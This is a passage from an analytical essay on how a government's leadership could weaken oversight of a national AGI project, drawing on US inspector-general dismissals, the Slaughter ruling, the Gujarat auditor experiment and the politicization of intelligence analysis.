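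The Court did not settle how freely the president can remove "inferior officers", who work under a department head, or what happens to ordinary civil servants' job protections. The leaders of a project's safety and audit teams would probably fall into one of these groups. A case about two dismissed immigration judges may settle part of the question. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes, had ruled that the president could remove the judges at will, and in June 2026 the full Federal Circuit appeals court agreed to review their dismissals (Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge*). CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* notes that the outcome could greatly affect federal workers.

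The president did not need a new ruling to dismiss inspectors general. The law has never required cause, only that the president give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons. On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving notice or reasons. In February he dismissed the inspector general of the foreign aid agency a day after that official published a critical report. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the January dismissals were unlawful, but she did not order the government to reinstate the eight who had sued. Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again 30 days later.

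The clearest recent case of several internal checks failing together came when a single decision removed the inspectors general of more than a dozen departments and agencies in one evening. Their offices and staff remained, so the checks did not disappear. But their successors know about the firings and will probably take them into account when investigating a project the president favors.

### The privacy board

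The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was an attempt to build a lasting check inside the executive branch. Congress created it on the advice of the 9/11 Commission to review how counterterrorism programs affect people's rights. The president nominates its five members, who come from both parties, and the Senate confirms them. Its staff can read classified material, and it advises both the president and Congress.

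On January 21, 2025, the White House told two of the board's members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days or lose their posts. Trump had nominated both in his first term. Their removal, with another member's planned departure, left the board with one member and no quorum. The Record reported that the board could not open or close projects without a quorum, although its staff could continue work that the members had already approved.

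The two men sued, and their case shows how slowly courts can respond. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, a judge ordered the government on May 21, 2025 to reinstate them. Six weeks later an appeals court suspended that order, then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. In mid-November 2026, James (2026) was still urging the judges to side with the board in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. By then Felten could not have returned even if he had won, because his right to stay on had run out in January.

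In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the D.C. Circuit reasoned that Congress had written no limit on removal into the board's statute, and that courts infer one only for bodies that judge cases, which this board does not. The two dismissed members objected that their removal would leave the board unable to do its legal duties. The judges answered that the Supreme Court had let dismissals at other agencies stand despite similar arguments. Congress could supply the missing limit by writing explicit protection into the statute of a purely advisory board, but nobody knows yet whether this would survive *Slaughter*. *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported on November 17 that judges were considering removals at two other small boards, so the limits of the *Slaughter* ruling are still in dispute.

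### Clearances, information, money and publication

A leader can stop an internal check without the publicity of a dismissal by refusing a security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance, because control of national secrets belongs to the president. The best example involves the surveillance program that Justice Department lawyers challenged in 2004. In early 2006 the department's ethics office opened an inquiry into whether its lawyers had acted properly in approving the program. President Bush refused the clearances the investigators needed, and the office closed the inquiry, although nobody had lost a job. The office reopened it more than a year later, in late 2007, after a new attorney general had arrived and the investigators had received their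 clearances.

Leaders can keep information from auditors even when the auditors have clearances. Under compartmentation, an inspector who has never heard of a program cannot ask to see it. The Inspector General Act also lets the secretary of defense stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an investigation that touches sensitive operations or intelligence, although congressional committees must then receive notice within 30 days. That notice is a safeguard because it tells another branch that the secretary has blocked an investigation.

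Records matter too, because an investigator who arrives years later has little other evidence. In October 2026, appeals judges questioned a government lawyer about the White House's attempt to do away with the Presidential Records Act, which makes a president's official papers public property. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* describes the judges looking for a limit on the president's authority over those papers. If the White House won, a president might be free to destroy written evidence that he had ordered engineers to make a model obey him personally.

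Money is a weaker means of control, because Congress decides how much each office receives, but the executive branch still has to release it. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that supports the inspectors general, and websites where many of them publish reports and take complaints went offline. The budget office later released part of the money after objections, including letters from senior Republican senators. A classified project's audit office would be easier to pressure this way, because few legislators would know that it had lost its funds.

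Finally, the leadership can delay publication of what a check has found. Section 702 of the main foreign surveillance law lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, under the supervision of a secret court. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reported on November 28 that the government had not released a ruling by that court, while Congress was considering whether to renew the law. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) argues that officials are breaking the law to hide their own misconduct. Laperruque is an advocate in this dispute, but the delay does harm whatever the motive. The judges could not be dismissed and did their job, yet legislators and voters lacked a public copy of their conclusions when it would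 have been most useful.

Surveillance also shows how separate ways of weakening oversight can combine. Dismissals in 2025 left the privacy board, which might have advised Congress on Section 702, without a quorum, and in 2026 the court's ruling was published late. There is no evidence that anyone planned the two together. A leader who set out to combine such measures would have several more available.

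### The argument for presidential control

The *Slaughter* majority had a serious argument for giving the president this power. It reasoned that officials who enforce the law against citizens use authority that voters gave to an elected president, and that if he cannot dismiss them, no one the voters chose is responsible for what they do. As quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that removal keeps officers "accountable to the President, and the President to the people." He cited the framers' choice of a single president over a committee and the way the First Congress set up the first departments in 1789. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, welcomed the end of a precedent that he considered long discredited. The three dissenting justices replied that the Constitution never mentions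 a removal power, that the early record is much more divided than the majority admitted, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

The argument about accountability may apply especially strongly to AGI. A board of experts that could stop a national project and that nobody could dismiss would itself be a small, unelected group with great power. If its members were wrong, or shared the interests of one company, voters could not correct them. An inspector can also be lazy, partisan or mistaken, and a president who could never replace one could fairly object.

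But Roberts's argument requires both that officials answer to the president and that the president answer to the people. Secrecy prevents the second, because voters cannot punish or reward a president for a project whose existence he has classified. The constitutional case for control over appointments is therefore much stronger for an announced project than for a hidden one, and it gives little support to the other levers, such as withholding a court's ruling.

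*Slaughter* also leaves Congress some ways to limit the damage from dismissals. The Congressional Research Service lists several, including Senate confirmation for more posts, minimum numbers of members for a decision, and votes that need support from both parties. When the privacy board lacked a quorum, its work stopped while surveillance went on. Congress could reverse the effect by forbidding any training run above a certain size unless a full board had approved it. Dismissing members would then halt the project until the Senate confirmed new ones. The weak links in Sandia's warheads worked on the same principle. The requirement would slow the project, a problem the Congressional Research Service warns about for such rules in general. A leader might also appoint temporary members or ignore the law. Courts have accepted general procedural rules of this kind but have not ruled on one written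 to restrain a single national security project.

### What an extra check adds

A simple formula shows why the number of checks matters less than what they depend on. Suppose that a violation has taken place. Let c be the chance that the leadership disables every internal check, let p be the chance that any one check misses the violation when the leadership leaves it alone, and let n be the number of checks. Then:

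P(all fail) = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

The first term covers cases in which the leadership intervenes, so the number of checks makes no difference. The second covers all other cases, in which a violation goes undetected only if every check separately misses it.

If c = 0.3, p = 0.2 and n = 3, the chance that all three checks miss a violation when the leadership doesn't interfere is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or one in 125. Including the 30 percent chance of interference raises this to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.008, which is about 0.306, or nearly one in three. A fourth internal check would lower it only to 0.301, and adding more could never bring it below 0.3. Adding an outside check instead would lower it to 0.4 × 0.306, or about 0.12, even if that check missed 40 percent of violations, twice the rate of each internal check without interference.

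These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured c for any government. Its value should depend on what the checks are meant to find. It might be high for an abuse the leader has planned and very low for a fault the leader would like to find. The table compares the two cases.

| Checks in place | Leader's own abuse (c = 0.3) | Technical fault (c = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Three internal | 30.6% | 1.8% |
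| Four internal | 30.1% | 1.2% |
| Three internal and one outside | 12.2% | 0.7% |

A fourth internal check removes about a third of the remaining risk from technical faults, so it may well be worth adding, but it removes almost none of the risk from the leader's own abuses. The outside check does better in both columns, though if c were below about 0.3 percent, the fourth internal check would do better, because each internal check is more accurate. So even a small chance that the leadership will interfere is enough for the argument to hold, however good insiders are at their jobs.

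The formula probably assumes too much independence in two places. First, it assumes that the internal checks miss faults independently of one another when the leadership doesn't interfere, though auditors who use the same tests or the same AI systems will often miss the same faults. Second, it assumes that the outside check fails independently of the leadership's decisions. But inspectors can enter a country only with its consent, and a leader who disables the internal checks may also shut out the inspectors. If that happened in half of such cases, the chance of total failure would be about 21 percent instead of 12.

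The arithmetic also leaves out some faults of outside inspection. Foreign inspectors answer to another leadership, which may want to exaggerate their findings or use the inspection to collect secrets, so they are a poor substitute for a safety team. But the host's leaders cannot fire them for their conclusions, and if those leaders expel them, other governments will know.

### Auditors who answered to the polluters

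There is good experimental evidence, from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, that auditors report differently when the people they audit stop choosing and paying them. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The court added safeguards: auditors needed qualifications and a certificate, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose the certificate for false reports. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

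Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this at some plants and compare the results. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned about half of these at random to a new system and left the rest under the old one for two years, 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

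- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, which was enough to cover the cost of real measurements. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

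Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system made false reports of compliance about 80 percent less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring better people.

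Plants under the new system also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. The reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The regulator could impose serious penalties, and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

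The finding about auditors probably carries over quite well to a state that builds AGI, because there too an inspector whose next job depends on the people he inspects has a reason to go easy on them. It also counts against relying on formal safeguards, since Gujarat already had certificates, rotation and penalties. But Duflo and colleagues tested four changes as one package, so they could not say how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from repeat measurements or better pay. They also caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. A hidden objective in an AI model is also far harder to measure twice than dust in a chimney.

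The largest difference is that Gujarat's factories had a government above them. The regulator could impose auditors on the plants, and the plants could not dismiss the regulator. When a state's leadership is being audited, nobody in the executive branch stands above it. A legislature could try to fill that gap by paying AGI auditors from a fund the executive could not touch and having a court draw their names from a list. This would be well worth trying, but the auditors would still need clearances. The Gujarat experiment supports making auditors independent of the party they audit, which a domestic institution can do if it is independent enough. It is not direct evidence for foreign inspectors, because all the auditors were local.

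### Branches that the leadership cannot dismiss

The main objection to this argument is that in a state with divided powers, not every internal check depends on the leadership. The American president, for example, cannot dismiss a senator or a federal judge, cancel an election, or close a newspaper.

Recent events solidly support the objection. The Supreme Court expanded the president's power in *Slaughter* but ruled against him in *Cook* on the same day. In November 2026 a federal appeals court blocked the Justice Department from searching journalists' records in a national security leak investigation. Tameez (2026), in *A federal appeals court blocks the DOJ from searching journalists’ records*, quotes the judge's remark that a free press will often expose "matters that the government might wish undisclosed". Intelligence officers have unusually weak job protection, but a divided court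 still ruled that officers dismissed for their work on diversity programs must be able to appeal, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*.

So the first premise is wrong as it stands, at least for the United States, and the argument needs a narrower one. Checks within the executive branch depend on the leadership for almost everything, while checks by other branches depend on it mainly for information and for compliance with their decisions.

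Courts depend on the executive to comply with their rulings, which is a real but limited weakness. A judge has no police force apart from the executive's, and delay can defeat a ruling even if nobody openly disobeys it. In September 2026, appeals judges were still hearing arguments about whether a judge could continue a contempt inquiry into March 2025 deportation flights to El Salvador (Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry*). Eighteen months is a long time in AI development, and elections are slower still. They also help only if voters know about the issue.

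Information matters more in a secret project, because even independent committees and courts may know only what the agency chooses to tell them. A legislative committee that the leadership could not disable, and that missed half of all violations, would cut the chance of total failure from the earlier figure of 31 percent to about 15 percent. If secrecy caused the same committee to miss nine violations in ten, the chance would be about 28 percent. The press has the same problem, and it sometimes withholds what it does learn. The *New York Times* delayed its story on the warrantless surveillance program for about a year, partly because officials had warned that publication would harm national security.

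Divided powers therefore help a great deal in restraining the leadership, provided that the other branches learn enough about the project, but they help less in assuring outsiders. A rival government may accept that American senators are independent of the president but still doubt that they would expose a military AI capability that frightened the rival, since senators from both parties would have patriotic reasons to keep quiet about it.

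### A one-party state

In China, the first premise is close to literally true. Since 2018, the first article of the constitution has described Communist Party leadership as the defining feature of the country's system. The courts answer to the Party, and in 2017 the chief justice publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. The legislature, the National People's Congress, has never voted down a law that Party leaders put before it. The Party and the state also control the domestic press.

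Some of China's internal checks are powerful. The Party's discipline commission, which works as one body with the state's anti-corruption agency, punishes hundreds of thousands of people a year, including generals and ministers. It could find fraud or negligence in an AGI project, and perhaps technical errors if it employed the right experts. But it reports to the top leadership, which decides whom it may investigate, so it is a tool for controlling subordinates. A leader could use it to remove engineers who objected to his orders.

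China's rule on term limits shows how a check on a leader can disappear. After Mao Zedong's death, the Party's leaders wanted to prevent another ruler like him, and the 1982 constitution limited the president to two terms. In March 2018 the National People's Congress abolished the limit by 2,958 votes to 2. The presidency is not the most powerful of Xi Jinping's posts, and the others had no formal limit, but the vote removed an obvious occasion for him to step down. Informal limits remain, such as the need to keep the support of senior colleagues and the army, but these give foreigners little assurance because foreigners can seldom observe them.

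China's leader could thus override almost every internal check on a Chinese AGI project, so outside inspectors would add more there than in a country with independent courts. Getting inspectors admitted would also be harder. China's leaders could refuse them without facing the hearings, lawsuits and hostile newspapers at home that an American president might face if the project were public.

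## Pressure on analysts and excluded critics

Intelligence analysts do much the same work that safety evaluators would do in a secret AGI project. They study evidence that few people are allowed to see and tell leaders what it means, even when the leaders hoped for a different answer. American agencies have done this since the 1940s. Congress and the agencies rewrote the rules after the worst mistakes, so the record gives some idea of which faults reform can fix.

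A fair way to read that record is to count a pattern of failure as unfixed only if it recurred after a reform aimed at it. The same test suits the committees and courts that oversee the agencies. A single scandal, however bad, does not meet the test, because officials may have learned from it. The test has limits, since a rule that halved a problem would still count as a failure. A reform that worked until later leaders dismantled it would also count as a failure, because a check on leaders has to survive the ones who dislike it.

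### Why leaders lean on analysts

Politicization means distorting an intelligence judgment, or punishing the analysts who made it, to suit a policy or a leader. The political scientist Joshua Rovner argues in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that it usually starts with overselling, when a leader publicly commits to a disputed policy and exaggerates the threat or the progress used to justify it. The leader then needs the intelligence agencies to agree, because voters and legislators assume the agencies have information they lack. A leader who had promised less could ignore analysts who disagreed.

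Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, builds on this account. She is a former CIA analyst who worked in the White House under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and she describes four forms that the pressure takes:

- A superior demands a different conclusion, or appoints someone who will supply it. In Baghdad in March 2005, a general sat down at Curlee's laptop, deleted the graph that showed attacks rising, and told her to print what was left for his call with the president. She printed it.
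- Nobody gives an order, but officials make the answer they want obvious by asking the same question repeatedly and choosing whom to invite to meetings. Curlee thinks this is probably the hardest form to prove, because analysts who give in can tell themselves that they were persuaded.
- Leaders leave the analysis alone and quote only the reports they like, often raw ones that nobody has evaluated.
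- Leaders dismiss or disgrace people who reached unwelcome conclusions, and everyone else draws the lesson.

In an AGI project, a manager could order evaluators to lower a risk rating, ask for new tests until a model passed one, brief the president only on the tests it passed, or remove the evaluators. Rovner's account suggests that the pressure would be greatest if the government announced the project but classified its results. The president would have promised the public a safe and winning system, and only a few insiders could contradict him. Leaders of a project whose existence was secret would have less need to promote it, but they would still have to justify it to each other and to its funders.

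### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

The standard example of direct manipulation is a 1967 dispute over how many people the United States was fighting in Vietnam. General William Westmoreland's command in Saigon counted just under 300,000. Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst who worked from captured documents, thought the true figure might be twice that. Most of the difference was part-time village militias and political organizers, whom the military wanted to leave out of the total.

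The officers had a respectable argument, since many militia members were old men, women or teenagers with few weapons. They also had a political motive. In August 1967 Westmoreland's deputy, Creighton Abrams, cabled that the command had been "projecting an image of success" and that reporters would draw gloomy conclusions from a higher number. President Lyndon Johnson's administration was then running a publicity campaign to show that the war was going well, which fits Rovner's account closely. In September the CIA's director, Richard Helms, accepted figures close to the military's.

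At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities at once in the Tet Offensive. The offensive discredited the claim that the enemy was running out of men, which the lower count had supported. It did not prove Adams's count correct, because the militias played a fairly small part in the attacks.

### The Iraq estimate of 2002

The case against Iraq was more complicated, because many analysts believed what the White House wanted to hear. In August 2002, before the agencies had written a full estimate on the subject, Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Senators asked for an estimate in September, before they voted on the war, and the agencies finished it in about three weeks. The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Inspectors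 later found that both judgments were wrong.

The Senate intelligence committee in 2004 and a presidential commission in 2005 found no analyst who had changed a judgment because of political pressure, though the commission added that the atmosphere had discouraged doubt. Analysts had relied on old assumptions and poor sources, including an Iraqi defector, code-named "Curveball", who had invented a story about mobile germ laboratories. Honest analysts can make such mistakes under any government.

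Curlee treats Iraq mainly as a case of selective quotation. A Pentagon unit, the Office of Special Plans, passed raw reports to senior officials outside the normal channels, and the public heard the alarming claims without most of the doubts. This reading is compatible with the two inquiries, because an official can quote selectively without changing anyone's mind. On this reading, better analysis alone would not have been enough.

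### What Congress and the agencies changed

In December 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the intelligence failure over Iraq. The act created a director of national intelligence to coordinate the agencies. It also set up three protections for analysis.

The first was a set of standards, which the director's office set out in 2007 in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysis must be objective, timely, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources. Analysts must also describe how reliable their sources are, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions. Under these rules, analysts who based an estimate on Curveball would have had to disclose that American analysts had never questioned him. Reviewers grade finished reports against the standards, so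 a manager who wants a stronger conclusion than the evidence allows has to break a written rule to get it.

Recorded dissent was the second protection. The law required the director to ensure that agencies considered alternative explanations, and the directive gave analysts ways to include a minority view in the text. Dissenting footnotes were much older than the law, but the new rules made them a duty instead of a concession and made it harder for managers to hide a disagreement behind vague wording that everyone could accept.

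Finally, the law required the director to appoint someone, now called the analytic ombudsman, whom analysts could approach about politicization or bias. Individual agencies also have ombudsmen. Analysts pressured by their own manager could go directly to the ombudsman, who could mediate, recommend changes or open an inquiry. The ombudsman worked for the director and could not overrule anyone.

### Politicization after the reforms

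Complaints returned within about a decade, under a Democratic president. In 2015 the director's office surveyed analysts at Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East and was then fighting the Islamic State. According to a Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News, 40 percent said that someone had tried to distort or suppress their analysis in the face of persuasive evidence, compared with an average of 13 percent elsewhere. The Pentagon's inspector general later found no proof that senior officers had falsified intelligence, although many analysts plainly believed they had. The episode suggests that the reforms may have failed, but it doesn't settle the question.

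The 2020 election produced much better evidence, because the ombudsman investigated. Analysts had complained to their managers about the handling of reports on Russian and Chinese interference, almost all without success. They turned to ombudsmen at three agencies, who took the matter to the director's ombudsman. He reported to the Senate on January 6, 2021. The acting director had delayed one memo on election threats for weeks, and it was edited in ways that appeared politically motivated. Officials had also drafted public talking points that misstated the agencies' agreed views.

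The ombudsman also found pressure from below. Some China analysts were reluctant to put their work forward because they disliked the administration's policies and did not want to support them. CIA managers pressed officers on loan to another office to withdraw from a memo that offered an alternative view of China's actions. The managers had leverage because these officers would eventually have to return to the CIA.

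Reviewers who checked the year's finished reports against the written standards found no politicization. The ombudsman found the problems only by reading emails and interviewing the people involved. An AGI project could have the same trouble with safety reports, since a report can meet every rule about evidence and wording even after someone has delayed it or removed its main warning. An auditor would find evaluators' drafts and messages at least as useful as their final reports.

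A 2022 survey by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) suggests how common such experiences were in a calmer period. Eighteen percent of respondents across the agencies said they had experienced distortion or suppression of analysis in the past year. The question covered every violation of Directive 203, so it would have counted heavy-handed editing as well as interference by political appointees. Only 59 percent knew what the director's ombudsman did, though 87 percent felt able to uphold the directive's standards.

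### The Venezuela assessment

The most direct test of the reforms came in 2025. The second Trump administration wanted to use the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport Venezuelans whom it linked to Tren de Aragua, a criminal gang. The act applies when a foreign government is at war with the United States or invading it, so the policy depended on whether Venezuela's government directed the gang. The White House put that question to the National Intelligence Council, senior analysts who write assessments for all the intelligence agencies. *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reconstructs most of what followed.

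| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late January | The White House asks for the assessment |
| Late February | The council finds that Venezuela's government probably does not direct the gang |
| March 15 | Trump invokes the Alien Enemies Act |
| March 20 | The *New York Times* reports the council's finding |
| March 24 | Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to intelligence director Tulsi Gabbard, tells the council's head to "rethink" it |
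| April 3 | Kent asks for rewriting so that nobody can use the document against Gabbard or the president |
| April 7 | The council issues a second memo with the same conclusion |
| May | The government releases the memo after a public records request, and Gabbard dismisses the council's acting head and his deputy |

The protections for analysis worked well until May. In its memo, the council explained that most agencies distrusted detained migrants who had linked the gang to Venezuelan officials, because the migrants had an incentive to say so. The FBI, which had conducted some of the interviews, believed them, and the council included its disagreement. The council also made clear how sure the agencies were and listed the evidence that would change their minds.

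CSIS offers an innocent explanation for Kent's request. A month had passed, new interviews had come in, and officials often ask analysts to revisit a question. The March email fits that explanation, though Kent also asked for "basic common sense". The April email fits it much less well, because protecting the president from a document has nothing to do with new evidence. Gabbard's office called the report about the emails false and accused the two dismissed officials of politicizing intelligence themselves. CSIS finds that accusation "extremely difficult to believe".

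Directive 203 did not protect the council's leaders from dismissal. Its standards bind the people who write an assessment, but the person who receives it can still remove them. The analysts had followed the rules and won the argument over the text, so their superiors' remaining option was to change the personnel.

### Further dismissals and a shrinking council

The removal of the Defense Intelligence Agency's director looks similar, but the motive is harder to establish. After American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Trump said that they had destroyed Iran's program. The agency's early assessment, made with low confidence, was that the strikes had delayed the program by months. In August the defense secretary dismissed the director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, and officials cited a loss of confidence in him. Curlee states flatly that the damage assessment was the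 cause. The timing and Trump's public anger make this likely, but other senior officers lost their posts at the same time.

The council itself then shrank. According to *The Philadelphia Inquirer*'s July 2026 article "U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1", about 20 people had left or lost their places on the council, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, and the official in charge was on administrative leave. The director's office as a whole was down to a little more than half of the roughly 2,000 people it had in January 2025.

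Many Republicans in Congress and some former intelligence officials had long argued that the office had outgrown its purpose. A source told CBS News (*ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*) that the people removed in one round in June had outdated tasks or none. That may well be true of some staff, but it is a less convincing reason to lose the officers who coordinated analysis of Russia and China.

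The remaining analysts appear to have become more cautious. In July 2026, the journalist Shane Harris reported in *The Atlantic* on the CIA ombudsman's latest annual survey of employees. He wrote that the number worried about political influence on analysis had "gone up significantly" since Trump's return, as quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026). Respondents particularly resented Gabbard's decision to revoke the clearances of more than three dozen current and former officials, according to Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026).

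The CIA has not published the survey's figures. Harris relied on people familiar with the results, participation was voluntary, and it is unclear how many employees responded, so the survey cannot show how widespread the fear is. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who will lead the House intelligence committee from January 2027, told Reuters that a second, legally required survey of all the intelligence agencies showed staff starting to feel "very real political pressure" in 2025 (The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*). Himes is a critic of the administration and is trying to declassify related material.

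Self-censorship is the most worrying possibility for an AGI project because it leaves little evidence. An auditor can compare drafts of a safety report to see what changed, but this won't reveal a report that an evaluator decided not to write.

### Who politicized first?

The administration says it is removing politics from intelligence. CIA director John Ratcliffe told a cabinet meeting in April 2025 that he was eliminating "well-documented politicization" by "bad actors in the past", according to Just Security. When Gabbard moved the National Intelligence Council from the CIA to her own headquarters, a spokesperson told reporters that this would end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. Critics saw an attempt to impose the administration's line, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

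Ratcliffe's main example is the agencies' assessment that Russia interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump. *CIA reviews report on Russian interference in the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (McLaughlin, 2025) reports that Ratcliffe asked senior CIA analysts in May 2025 to examine how their predecessors had written it. They found real faults: their predecessors had worked to a compressed timetable and under excessive compartmentation, and those analysts' superiors had included the Steele dossier, a set of unverified claims about Trump, over the objections of senior analysts.

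Curlee accepts these criticisms, but she points out that the Senate intelligence committee had examined the assessment and upheld it with support from both parties. She also objects that, alongside the review, Ratcliffe denounced the assessment in the press and officials referred John Brennan, the CIA's director in 2016, for criminal investigation. Analysts could reasonably conclude that a judgment they wrote today might put them before a grand jury ten years later.

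In February 2026 Ratcliffe withdrew or ordered major revisions to 19 older reports. According to the CIA (2026), the President's Intelligence Advisory Board had reviewed hundreds of reports from the past decade, and the agency's deputy director agreed that these 19 fell short of the agency's standards and were not independent of politics. The agency released three of them with redactions, covering women in violent white extremist movements, pressure on gay activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. The report on contraceptives dates from July 2020, in Trump's first term.

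In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, Stabile (2026) tested the report on extremism against later events. The report stated in 2021 that women were becoming important in propaganda and recruitment. In 2025 a court sentenced Dallas Humber, an American woman who had recruited and made propaganda for a terrorist network, to 30 years in prison. The report also focused on supporters of two groups that the first Trump administration had named in its counterterrorism strategy. One accurate report doesn't vindicate the other 18, but checking a judgment against what happened, as Stabile did, is better than anything in the CIA's announcement, which identified no specific error in any report.

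Less partisan evidence gives some support to the administration's general complaint. The 2021 ombudsman's finding about China analysts describes the kind of bias that Trump's officials allege. The Intercept (2024) describes a study in which the intelligence scholar John Gentry found "politicization by omission" under Barack Obama, when analysts left out matters that might displease their superiors. Choosing topics to please a president is a form of politicization even if every sentence is accurate.

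But whether Ratcliffe or his critics are right, politicization recurred after Directive 203, a reform meant to prevent it. Ratcliffe says analysts and their managers politicized a major assessment in 2016, nine years after the directive came into force. His critics say he and Gabbard did the same in 2025 and 2026.

### The planners who kept their own analysts out

Leaders can also avoid criticism by keeping critics from learning enough to object. Compartmentation lets them do this without threatening or dismissing anyone, and because it also has a legitimate purpose, it is hard to tell when officials are misusing it.

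The classic example is the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles in Cuba to start the overthrow of Fidel Castro, and his forces defeated them in less than three days. The operations side of the agency, under Richard Bissell, planned the landing without the analytical side. The head of the analytical side, Robert Amory, had made 26 amphibious assaults in the Pacific during the Second World War, but nobody officially told him about the plan or asked his opinion.

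Amory's colleagues had relevant doubts. In December 1960 the agencies had formally judged that Castro was firmly in control and that domestic opposition was unlikely to threaten him soon. Bissell's planners hoped the landing would encourage Cubans to turn against Castro, and the people best able to question this hope worked in the same agency. The secrecy shut Amory out more effectively than it kept the plan from Castro, since the *New York Times* had reported in January 1961 that Americans were training an anti-Castro force in Guatemala.

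The analysts might not have stopped the invasion. President John F. Kennedy had other reasons to go ahead, and supporters of the plan later blamed him for canceling air strikes. In a severe report, the CIA's inspector general found that the agency had gathered too little information about Castro's strength and had misjudged the information it had. His conclusions were useful but came after the invasion, and the CIA kept the report secret until 1998.

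### The aluminum tubes

The experts on Iraq's aluminum tubes were closer to the decision but still had little effect. In 2001 American officials learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength tubes. CIA analysts believed the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. The Energy Department's specialists, who knew far more about centrifuges, thought the tubes were the wrong size. Their diameter, 81 millimeters, exactly matched that of an artillery rocket Iraq already made.

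The Energy Department recorded its dissent in the 2002 estimate but weakened it by agreeing, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. By then the White House had already told the public about the tubes. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that they were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". The Energy Department instructed its staff not to discuss the subject with reporters.

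The agencies published an unclassified version of the estimate in October. They wrote that most specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges and that some thought they were for conventional weapons, but did not reveal that the doubters included the government's leading centrifuge experts. Readers would naturally side with the majority, but might have sided with the doubters if they had known this. Members of Congress could read the classified version, but few did before they voted for war.

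The Energy Department's specialists had clearances, access to the evidence and a formal way to disagree, but they had no way to reach the wider audience that the White House was addressing. A dissenting safety team in an AGI project could be in the same position, with an accurate objection recorded in an annex while the president told the country that all his experts agreed the model was safe.

### Sharing after September 11

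After September 11, reformers tried to loosen compartmentation because agencies had failed to share clues about the hijackers. A 2004 law required the president to build a system for sharing information about terrorism. In 2009 the national intelligence director ordered agencies to let cleared staff find out that relevant material existed and ask for it. An agency could refuse, but the requester could appeal, ultimately to the director. The director could exempt especially sensitive material from these rules.

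These rules help an analyst in one agency who needs a document from another. They do much less for someone in Amory's position, because planners can still put a new operation in the exempt category. Willing leaders can invite critics anyway, as they did before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Very few people knew of the plan, and no rule forced officials to consult skeptics. But before the president decided, officials brought in a small group of fresh analysts to attack the evidence that bin Laden was in the house. The group put the odds that he was there between 40 and 60 percent, well below the figure of some CIA analysts. President Obama went ahead knowing how doubtful the evidence was.

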